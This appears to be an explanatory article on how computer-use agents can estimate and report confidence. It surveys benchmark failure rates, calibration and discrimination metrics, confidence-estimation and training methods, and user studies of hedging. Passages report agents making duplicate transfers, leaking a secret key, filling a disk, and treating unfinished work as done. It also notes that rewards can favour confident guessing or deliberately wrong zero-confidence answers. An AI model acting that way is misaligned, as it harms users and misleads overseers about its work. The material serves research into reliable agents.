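# How computer-use agents can communicate confidence and uncertainty to users

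## What a computer-use agent can be unsure of

A computer-use agent, or GUI agent, is an AI system that does tasks through a graphical interface by reading the screen and then clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes how companies have long automated repetitive office work with scripts, which follow fixed rules and need manual repair when a layout changes. The newer agents use a large language model instead of a script, usually one that accepts images as well as text. A user describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent works out the steps.

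A script tends to break on an unfamiliar screen, and somebody notices. A computer-use agent will usually find something to click, and a wrong click looks the same as a right one. This is why there is interest in having agents report their confidence to users, as a number or phrase expressing how likely an action, an answer or a whole piece of work is to be correct.

### The loop

The agent works in a loop. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of automatically checked tasks) covering desktops, phones and the web, describes a typical version. A controlling program sends the model the user's instruction, a screenshot of the current screen, and the last three steps (one action each) with their screenshots. The model replies with a short comment and an action, often a line of code that clicks at given coordinates. The controlling program saves the comment, carries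 out the action, waits for the screen to settle, and takes a new screenshot for the next round. The whole sequence of steps for one task is a run. It ends when the model outputs "done" or "fail", or when it reaches a step limit, which is 300 for most OS-Omni tasks.

This format does not prompt the model to report its confidence. The comment may express doubt, but the controlling program does not act on comments. The list of actions that Shen and colleagues give also does not include asking the user a question, so an agent that cannot tell which of two addresses to use can only pick one or give up.

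When a chatbot gets a fact wrong, the user can read the answer before acting on it. A computer-use agent's output is the action itself. Many actions, such as opening the wrong menu, are easy to reverse, but a payment or a sent email is not. In OS-Omni's mock bank, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026), a benchmark of 108 long tasks in office, creative and technical software, reports that an agent uploaded a code project as asked and published a secret access key along with it.

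Errors also carry over, because the model chooses each action based on a screen that its earlier actions produced. If it picks the wrong address at step 4, the address is still wrong at step 20, and by then it looks settled. In one of the purchasing tasks that Yuan and colleagues examined, the agent often failed to fully correct an early decision in its plan after later messages contradicted it. To take invented numbers, if each step has a 98% chance of being right and a single mistake ruins the task, a 20-step run succeeds 67% of the time and a 100-step run 13% of the time. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so these figures are too pessimistic, but they show why one safe-looking step is little evidence that the whole run will succeed.

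The user may be doing something else while the agent works, since the point of delegating is to free up their time. The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and few people will watch an agent do a task that long.

### How often agents fail

Computer-use agents no longer fail very often on short tasks. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results for an older set of mostly brief desktop tasks, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best system at 90.2%.

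Agents do much worse on long tasks. In the June 2026 paper on OSWorld 2.0, the best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. To fully complete a task, an agent must pass every checkpoint in it, and tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, according to the research institute Epoch AI. None of the models whose results Yuan and colleagues plotted against task length finished any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

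Scores have risen quickly since. By late November 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 44.33%, on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark. The leaderboard also lists a score of 31.43% for the same model at the same effort setting, with no explanation for the difference. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, warns that the benchmark's June and August releases differ in tasks and grading, so small gaps between entries mean little. The best agents still seem to leave more than half of these tasks unfinished or wrong somewhere.

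OS-Omni's tasks are shorter, taking a person about 68 interactions, and the best agent there (Claude Opus 5.5) succeeds on 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. An agent's success rate can vary widely between operating systems. Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 95.8% of the Linux tasks but 18.8% of those on an iPhone system. A user who learned to trust it on Linux would trust it too much on the iPhone system, so a confidence signal ought to reflect the difference.

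### Five doubts about one order

Suppose a user types, "Order the usual printer ink and have it sent to the office." The agent opens a browser and finds the shop, but at various points it has good reason to be unsure.

An agent can be unsure what the user means. "The usual" might be the cartridge in the last order or the one in most orders, and the account may hold two addresses that could be "the office". The order history may settle this, but if the last three orders were for three different cartridges, only the user knows. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested how much unclear instructions matter by rewriting the instructions for the older OSWorld tasks to make the conditions for success explicit. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained less, from 70.2% to 73.1%. The rewriting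 drew on the scripts that grade the tasks, so the new instructions probably spelled out more than a real user would. Still, GPT-5's gain of about ten points is large for a change of wording. An agent that can ask the user a question may still not do so. OSWorld 2.0 includes a simulated user who answers questions, but in a visa-paperwork task the weaker runs submitted an incomplete application without asking for the missing financial evidence.

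Even when the agent understands the request, it can be wrong about what is on the screen. The standard cartridge and the high-capacity one may differ by two letters in a long product name. "Deliver to: Home" may be in small grey type, or below the edge of the window, where no screenshot shows it. Shen and colleagues list misread text and labels as a type of failure separate from wrong clicks, and see it especially in forms and calendars.

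An agent can also be unsure where to click. Researchers use the term "grounding" for turning an instruction such as "press Save" into the screen coordinates of the right element. On many shop pages, "Add to basket" sits beside "Buy now", and an agent can read both labels correctly, choose the right one and still produce coordinates that land on the other. OS-Omni describes clicking a neighbouring button as a typical grounding error. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which splits over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals to see where runs go wrong, also counts click mistakes among the important failures. Even accurate coordinates can miss if the target moves. In an OSWorld 2.0 booking task, a promotional pop-up keeps moving, and the agent clicks where the close button was when it took the screenshot. Methods for scoring single clicks are mainly meant to measure this uncertainty about location.

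It can be hard to tell from the outside whether an agent misread the screen or misclicked. Shen and colleagues offer an optional test in which the agent names one of several labelled marks drawn on the possible targets in the screenshot, instead of giving coordinates. If the agent fails without the marks but succeeds with them, the original error was probably a misclick.

Even when an agent clicks the right button, it may not know whether the click worked. If the page is slow and the basket still shows zero, the agent must decide whether to click again. If the shop did register the first click, the second one buys a second cartridge. The opposite mistake, assuming that an unfinished task is done, is at least as familiar. Shen and colleagues describe agents that make the visible edit and then never save, send or confirm it. In the ink example, the agent would fill the basket but never place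 the order. An agent can often settle this doubt easily by taking another screenshot or looking at the order page, yet agents put little effort into checking. Yuan and colleagues classed about a tenth of agents' activity as verification, and under 7% as recovering from mistakes or repairing them.

The user cares about whether the right ink will arrive at the office. This fifth doubt, about the whole task, depends on more than the other four combined. Every click can be correct and the order can still fail because the stored card has expired, and a doubtful step can turn out harmless because the agent goes back and fixes it. The best agent in the OSWorld 2.0 paper earned 54.8% of the available partial credit but completed only 20.6% of tasks, so much of the failed work is partly right and easy to mistake for finished work.

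Some uncertainty about whether a run will succeed remains even when nothing about the task is unknown. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a GPT-5 agent attempt each OSWorld task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. On about two-fifths of the tasks, then, the agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others with the same instruction, so forecasting either a 0% or a 100% chance of success would have been wrong.

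"80% sure" is only informative if it is clear what the 80% refers to. If an agent shows 95% because it has located a button precisely, a user may well mistake this for confidence about the address. The right response also depends on what the agent is unsure of. If it is unsure what the user meant, it should ask. If it is unsure what is on the screen, it should zoom in or scroll, and if it is unsure whether the click worked, it should wait and look again. Neither the agent nor the user can tell which of these to do from a single number that combines all five kinds of uncertainty.

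### The chance of an error and its cost

Equally likely errors can differ in how much harm they do. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of hitting the button next to the one it wants. If it aims for "Buy now" and hits "Add to basket", the mistake adds one click. If it aims for "Add to basket" and hits "Buy now", it may have bought the ink and sent it to the shop's stored default address.

An agent's stated confidence should describe only the chance that it is right. If the agent lowers the number on risky actions to make itself more careful, the number no longer predicts how often it is right, and nobody can check it against results. The user also can't tell "this is probably wrong" from "this is probably right, but a mistake would be serious". Deciding whether to act is a separate calculation that uses both the chance of a mistake and how serious it would be.

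An action can also cause serious harm when the agent has no doubt that it will work. Yuan and colleagues describe an agent that noticed the disk had about 398 MB free and downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway, until the disk was full. Complete confidence in the download would not have protected the user, because the download was harmful if it succeeded.

### Judging a confidence figure

The basic test of an agent's confidence is calibration, which means that its stated confidence matches its actual success rate. For example, about 80% of the actions it rates at 80% should succeed. Checking this requires a record of many actions, with the agent's stated confidence in each and whether it succeeded.

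The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the clicks into bands by stated confidence, finds the gap in each band between average confidence and actual success, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the clicks:

ECE = Σ (clicks in band ÷ all clicks) × |actual success − stated confidence|

Take 100 invented clicks from an agent that only ever gives two ratings.

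| Stated confidence | Clicks | Right | Actual success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 15 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each band holds half the clicks, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20, where zero would be perfect. On average, this agent's confidence figures are off by 20 percentage points. The table shows that the agent is overconfident in both bands. The ECE doesn't show the direction of the errors, so an agent that was underconfident by the same amounts would also score 0.20.

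Good calibration doesn't guarantee that an agent's confidence will help users pick out errors. An agent that reports 70% confidence before every click and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for good and bad clicks. If the user tells it to ask whenever its confidence falls below 80%, it will ask before every click, and if the user lowers the threshold to 60%, it will never ask. The same problem applies to whole tasks. Forecasting a 20.6% chance of success on every OSWorld 2.0 task would have been perfectly calibrated for the best agent in the June paper, but wouldn't have shown which tasks the agent would finish.

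That agent lacks discrimination, which is commonly measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct click has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every correct click has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The agent that always reports 70% confidence scores exactly 0.5 because it produces only ties.

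The 100 clicks in the table do better. There are 55 right and 45 wrong, which makes 2,475 pairs of one right click and one wrong click. The right click has the higher rating in 1,400 pairs (40 right clicks at 0.9 against 35 wrong ones at 0.6), the two tie in 925, and the wrong click has the higher rating in 150. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,400 + 462.5) ÷ 2,475, or about 0.75. The agent overstates its chances by a wide margin, but its ratings still give a fair indication of which clicks are doubtful.

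That is the better of the two faults. If the pattern holds on new clicks, a developer can display 0.8 wherever the agent reports 0.9, and 0.3 wherever it reports 0.6. The ECE then drops to zero, and the AUROC stays at 0.75 because the order of the clicks has not changed. Relabelling cannot help the agent that always reports 70%. It needs a new source of information about which clicks are likely to go wrong.

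## How well language models state their own confidence in text

Researchers developed most methods for measuring an AI system's confidence by testing language models on text questions, where they can check the model's answers against an answer key. The three main methods are reading the probabilities the model gave to its own words, checking whether repeated attempts agree, and asking the model how confident it is.

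The question "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" can show how they differ. The answer is Astana, but the city was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022, and Almaty was the capital until 1997. All three names appear in the text that models learn from. The model outputs in this example are invented.

### Reading the token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. Suppose it writes "Ast" with probability 0.60 and then "ana" with probability 0.98. The probability of the whole answer is 0.60 × 0.98, or about 0.59. A longer answer multiplies more of these numbers together, so it would look doubtful just for being long. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, correct for this by averaging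 the logarithms of the probabilities over the n tokens and converting back:

confidence = exp[(1/n) × Σ log p(token)]

For "Astana" this gives the square root of 0.60 × 0.98, or about 0.77.

The method takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes these probabilities anyway. But the developer needs to see them, and companies that sell access to their models often withhold the probabilities.

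Token probabilities also depend on how the answer is worded. Some of the 40% that did not go to "Ast" went to "Nur-Sultan", which is the same city. Reasoning before answering distorts the probabilities further. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out that a model has usually committed to an answer during its reasoning, so the tokens of the final answer get probabilities close to 1. In their test on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, token probabilities were far too high, with a poor ECE of 0.36, but still ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of any method they tried there.

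In an early variant, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked the model whether an answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true" as the confidence.

### Comparing repeated samples

The second method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens. Suppose ten attempts give "Astana" six times, "Nur-Sultan" twice and "Almaty" twice. Agreement on "Astana" is 60% if only exact matches count, but 80% if a second model compares the answers and groups "Astana" and "Nur-Sultan" as names for the same city.

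Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds on this grouping by meaning. It measures how widely the samples spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ (share of samples in group) × ln(share of samples in group)

The entropy is about 0.50 for groups with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Counting the three names separately would give 0.95, which overstates the uncertainty. If every sample meant the same thing, the entropy would be zero.

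Tao and colleagues note that semantic entropy describes a question, not any particular answer. "Astana" and "Almaty" come from the same ten samples, so both would have an entropy of 0.50. A more useful score for a single answer is the share of samples that agree with it, which is 0.8 for Astana and 0.2 for Almaty.

Sampling works with any model, because it needs only the text of the answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that semantic uncertainty was the most robust of the signals it evaluated, but that the repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, drew 20 extra samples per question, citing evidence that more would add little and that ten are generally enough. Using a second model to compare the answers adds further computation. An agent that did this before each click would repeat all of that work at every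 step. It would also have to compare proposed actions before carrying any of them out, because it can't repeat an action such as sending a payment just to check whether the attempts agree.

Agreement between samples also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If all ten samples were "Almaty", the semantic entropy would be zero even though the answer was wrong.

### Asking the model

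The third method is to ask the model for a number along with its answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 and tells the model that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip, and 25 a random guess among the four options. In the running example, the model might reply "Astana, 95". This adds a few tokens to one reply and works with any model.

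A developer can also ask a model to express doubt in ordinary words and have a second model convert the hedges (phrases such as "I think" or "probably") into a number. Tao and colleagues compared this method with stated numbers and token probabilities in 80 models on a hard multiple-choice exam, and it gave the best calibration and discrimination overall. Some of that advantage is an artefact, at least for small models. They often ignored the instructions, and the second model rated those replies as uncertain. Many of the replies were wrong, so the ratings looked accurate even though they reflected badly formed replies rather than expressions of doubt.

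| Method | Access needed | Extra computation | Confidence in "Astana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's probabilities | Almost none | 0.77 |
| Agreement among samples | Text output only | About ten more answers, plus comparisons | 0.80 |
| Stated number | Text output only | A few tokens | 0.95 |

One answer can't show which of these figures is best calibrated.

### How accurate the figures are

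ConfidenceBench tests the confidence that models state as numbers. For this benchmark, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and asked 15 models each question three times. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A volunteer with internet access answered the same questions, with one minute for each.

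| Answered by | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 |

The best models' stated confidence differs from their actual accuracy by seven to nine percentage points on average, which is close enough to be useful. But accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. Claude Opus 4.5 gets nearly as many questions right as Opus 4.6 but has twice the calibration error. A newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated either. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models, and nearly all its confidence ratings were either close to 25 or between 80 and 100. A developer who switches an agent to a cheaper model should measure its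 calibration again.

The main measure in ConfidenceBench is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Guessing every answer at random and always reporting 25% would give a score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of them, even though it answered more than two-thirds of the questions correctly, because its confident errors raised its score more than its right answers lowered it.

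These results may overstate how well the models state their confidence. The prompt includes the confidence that a pure guess deserves, and open questions have no such minimum. The unknowable questions are also flawed, because the stronger models appropriately reported about 25% confidence on them but were right far more often, while the volunteer got 28% right. Perhaps the wording of the options hinted at the answers.

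ffrench-Constant and colleagues do not report AUROC. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, do, for five smaller models with publicly available weights, on four sets of questions. The confidence these models stated had an average ECE of 0.433 and an average AUROC of 0.702. So the numbers were badly inflated, and yet a right answer outranked a wrong one about 70% of the time. The gap between 0.433 and the best ConfidenceBench results doesn't measure progress, because both the models and the questions were different.

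Kim and Kang's main finding is that an answer's token probability predicts correctness better when measured after the prompt that produced the answer than after the question alone. For the same answers, the AUROC was 0.568 after the question alone, barely better than guessing, and 0.757 after the original prompt, higher than for the model's stated confidence. Average token confidence also rose from 0.149 to 0.732. The ECE stayed at about 0.31 only because the token probabilities went from underconfident to overconfident.

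This may help explain why earlier comparisons disagreed. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, while Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that stated confidence was too high and that agreement among samples worked better. In Kim and Kang's tests, changing the preceding text clearly reversed which of the two signals had the better AUROC in 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set. Anyone logging token probabilities for an agent should read them in the context where the agent produced the action, and keep that context with the log.

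The models also rated answers given to them. Their stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it tended to be higher for a model's own wrong answers. This is a reason to be cautious about having a model approve its own work.

### Why training can reward confident guessing

Many recent models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. Damani and colleagues describe the standard reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Training therefore favours guessing over saying "I don't know", which earns 0, because even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average. The reward also ignores any confidence the model states, so it gives the model no incentive to state its confidence accurately. An agent trained only on whether its tasks pass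 or fail would have the same incentive to guess.

Their alternative is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The part subtracted is the Brier score for that one answer. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1. With zero confidence, the reward is 0 either way.

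If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p, and is then p². For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, reporting 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, while claiming certainty earns −0.40. Because p² grows with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A reward for calibration alone wouldn't guarantee this. Damani and colleagues warn that a model could then be perfectly calibrated by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

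They tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights. They trained it on a version of HotpotQA with none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for each answer removed, so that the model often lacked evidence it needed. They then tested the trained model on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Questions | Reward used in training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
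| HotpotQA | Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | Right or wrong only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the standard reward, the model's stated confidence gave no indication of which answers were right. RLCR made it informative while lowering accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point. On unfamiliar questions, stated confidence ranked answers almost as well, but the numbers were still off by 21 points on average. A developer with records from the new task could correct much of that error by relabelling the confidence scores. The model was also still inconsistent on these questions, sometimes giving high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

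Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from extra reasoning. When Damani and colleagues told the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, the ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without this analysis, and its replies were less than half their usual length.

Tao and colleagues found that Qwen3 models were better calibrated after their developer's post-training (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) and better again with reasoning switched on. This is compatible with the account of training above, because post-training includes much more than a right-or-wrong reward. The problem is a reward that ignores confidence, and a developer can change that reward.

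### Whether the wording matches the model's doubt

Most answers contain no number at all, and a reader judges the confidence from the wording. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, first set out how to measure whether the wording reflects the model's own uncertainty. They estimated that uncertainty by sampling 20 more answers and counting how many contradicted the original. A second model rated how decisive the original sounded, meaning how likely a reader would think it was to be true from the wording alone. Then, averaging over the claims in an answer,

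faithfulness = 1 − average |decisiveness − internal confidence|

If 4 of the 20 samples contradict "The capital is Astana", the internal confidence is 0.8. The sentence sounds certain, so its decisiveness is about 1 and its faithfulness is 0.8. If half the samples had contradicted it, its faithfulness would have been 0.5, and "I think it's Astana, but I'm not sure" would have scored higher. Hedging an answer that the samples consistently support also lowers the score.

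Faithful wording reflects the model's own confidence, while calibration compares that confidence with the facts. If a model answers "Almaty" every time it is sampled, then "The capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty" is faithful but wrong. An agent can therefore describe its doubts accurately to the user and still be sure of wrong answers or doubt correct ones.

To compare models, Yona and colleagues gave each level of internal confidence equal weight, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. Without special instructions, the GPT and Gemini models of the time scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they answered decisively even when they were uncertain. Asking them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, but most scores stayed below 0.6. The models hedged more, but often in answers they were confident about.

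In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions and again found scores near or below 0.5 without instructions. Choosing the best of several simple prompts for each set of questions brought the average scores to between 0.50 and 0.62. Prompts that told the model to reflect on its own confidence did better, with gains of up to 61%. Two of the three calibration methods they added sharply reduced the faithfulness of the models' wording. For GPT-4o mini on one set of questions, the score fell from 0.57 to 0.21 with one method and 0.13 with the other.

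A model might still use hedges consistently, even if it doesn't use them as people do. If it always used "perhaps" when its internal confidence was 0.9, a developer could translate the word into that number. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this on 13 models in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* by calculating the average internal confidence behind each hedge. When these averages were used to predict GPT-5's internal confidence, the typical error was about 0.11 on similar questions and 0.26 on other kinds of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were only 0.08 and 0.12, partly because its hedges all stood for nearly the same level of confidence. A fixed table that turns "probably" into a percentage would therefore be unreliable for an agent that moves between spreadsheets, shops and email.

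Training has achieved more than prompting. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains a model to match its hedges to how much its own answers vary. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) handled confidence figures and wording in separate steps. They first trained the model to attach a confidence figure to each sentence, rewarding figures that matched the agreement among its samples. Among the attempts that did well, they gave extra weight to those where the model had also correctly predicted how good the match would be. A second model then rewrote the answer, replacing the figures with suitable hedges.

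On a revised version of the faithfulness score, this raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.82 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. The 2025 training method reached 0.66 and 0.67 on the same two models. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with prompts designed to help them. But GPT-5 answered 69% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% for the trained Llama model and 57% for the trained Qwen model.

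If an agent keeps its confidence number separate from the wording shown to users, the developer can log the number and check it against results, and can change the phrasing for different users without retraining the model.

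## How people respond to uncertainty in text answers

A model can hedge in the right places without helping its users, because they may ignore or misinterpret the hedges. Overreliance means accepting the system's work when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting or redoing it when it is right. Making people doubt everything is an easy way to reduce overreliance, so anyone testing a hedge or a confidence figure also has to count the correct answers that people reject because of it.

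Most of the evidence comes from chatbots and search assistants, where people read an answer and decide whether to accept it.

### How much of the model's doubt reaches the reader

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. Each of the 301 participants was given 40 questions, either trivia or exam questions that most people can't answer without training. In the first experiment, participants read the model's answer and its usual explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

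| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The token probabilities gave a fair indication of which answers were wrong, but readers were only slightly better than guessing at identifying them. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. These models are old, but newer ones write at least as fluently, so there is little reason to expect readers to judge their answers better.

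The participants could not make up for this with their own knowledge. When they answered the exam questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, and the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

### How much a hedge changes

The largest effects come from a trivia game. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people about the capitals of obscure countries and showed them only the beginning of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". Participants could rely on the agent or say they would look up the answer later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and equally often when it was a plain statement such as "The answer is...". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Users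 will probably also take a computer-use agent's unhedged comments as a sign that it is sure of each step.

A swing from 90% to 10% is probably close to the largest effect a hedge can have, because the participants never saw the answer, seldom knew it themselves, and had to rely on the phrase alone.

*I’m Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in conditions closer to ordinary use. Its 404 participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw full replies, with links to sources, from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. One of these three groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half of the replies began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

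| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly | Willingness to use it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| No AI system | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |

The fourth group never saw the system's answers, so its 58.4% shows how often people would have reached the same answer anyway.

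First-person hedges lowered agreement by only six points, but accuracy rose by nine. Because the system was right on half of the questions, these averages give a rough estimate of how often participants accepted right and wrong answers. Without hedges, participants accepted about 67% of the wrong answers. With first-person hedges they still accepted about 52%, while agreement with the right answers stayed at roughly 95% or above. The figures are approximate because the published averages come from a fitted statistical model, but they are consistent with an exploratory analysis in which Kim and colleagues attributed the gain in accuracy to reduced overreliance.

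Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. The first-person group was about as accurate on hedged answers (75.7%) as on unhedged ones (73.6%). The hedges seem to have made people warier of the whole system, which helped because the system was so often wrong. With a more reliable system, the same wariness would mostly waste time. Suppose hedges lead a user to check one action in five, with no relation to which actions are wrong. Half of those checks will find an error if half of the actions are wrong, but only one in ten will if 10% are wrong.

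Participants' reports were a poor guide to their behavior. In the three groups with the system, people reported using the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions, but clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have read only the titles of the links. Anyone testing a confidence signal should ask users whether they check the work and also record whether they do.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

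Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", had significant effects on agreement and accuracy, while impersonal hedges did not. But when they compared the two wordings directly, neither measure differed significantly, so these results don't establish that agents should prefer the first-person wording. People were clearly less willing to use the system when it used first-person hedges.

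The results look different when hedged and unhedged answers are compared within each group. In the impersonal group, agreement was 84.7% for unhedged answers and 70.9% for hedged ones. In the first-person group, it was 79.5% and 73.4%, a difference that was not significant. Perhaps people take "I'm not sure" as a sign of a weakness in the system and discount everything it produces, but take "It's not clear" as a sign that the question is difficult. If so, impersonal wording may suit an agent that is confident about most of an order but can't tell which address is the office. One experiment with eight questions is limited evidence for this, so a developer should test both wordings.

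Participants' ratings of how humanlike the system seemed did not differ between the groups. These ratings matter because first-person wording could make a system seem more human, and so more trustworthy than it is.

The drop in willingness to use the system could still discourage a company from adding hedges. Zhou and colleagues examined the ratings that developers use in post-training language models and found that the raters, too, were biased against text expressing uncertainty. Training on such ratings would teach a model to sound sure.

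### Length, explanations and friendliness

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each reply expressed low, medium or high confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and was long, short or only a statement of the answer and the confidence. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths of these three formats were 115, 34 and about 9 words.

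More certain wording made readers more confident, as it should. Long explanations also made them more confident than short ones, and short ones more than bare statements, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their judgements was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, with moderate statistical evidence of no real difference. A long explanation can therefore partly cancel the effect of a hedge at its start. This could matter for computer-use agents because the trace they show users (a record of plans, actions and comments) contains a lot of plausible text.

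In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, a 2025 experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect responses. People relied less on incorrect responses when the explanation contradicted itself or the response came with sources. Both give the reader something to check, unlike a well-written explanation. But a source helps only if the reader can open it. In the records of real conversations discussed below, about 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, and 1.3% included a web address.

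Friendliness has a smaller effect. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used a similar trivia game to test whether people respond differently to the same phrase in different settings. In one of its three experiments, each with 50 participants, people played with two agents that used identical expressions of confidence, but one began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!". The greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% and of its competence by 8%, but reliance by only 1.7%. People who saw the greeting agent as more competent relied on it about 30% more than those who saw it as less competent, but this correlation doesn't show that greetings would make anyone 30% more reliant.

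### What readers take the words and numbers to mean

Older psychological research, cited by Zhou and colleagues in *REL-A.I*, shows that people vary greatly in how much certainty they read into phrases such as "likely" or "very confident", but that each person interprets them fairly consistently. Zhou and colleagues therefore had each participant play with more than one agent and compared that person's choices.

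The same reader can also respond differently to the same phrase. People relied significantly less on a moderate phrase such as "I believe it's..." when it came from an agent that usually sounded certain than from one that usually sounded unsure. They also relied about 10% more on answers to questions that involved calculation. Readers seem to compare a phrase with how the agent normally talks, so making an agent hedge more often also changes what its existing hedges convey. Models also use hedges inconsistently across tasks, as Liu and Cohan showed.

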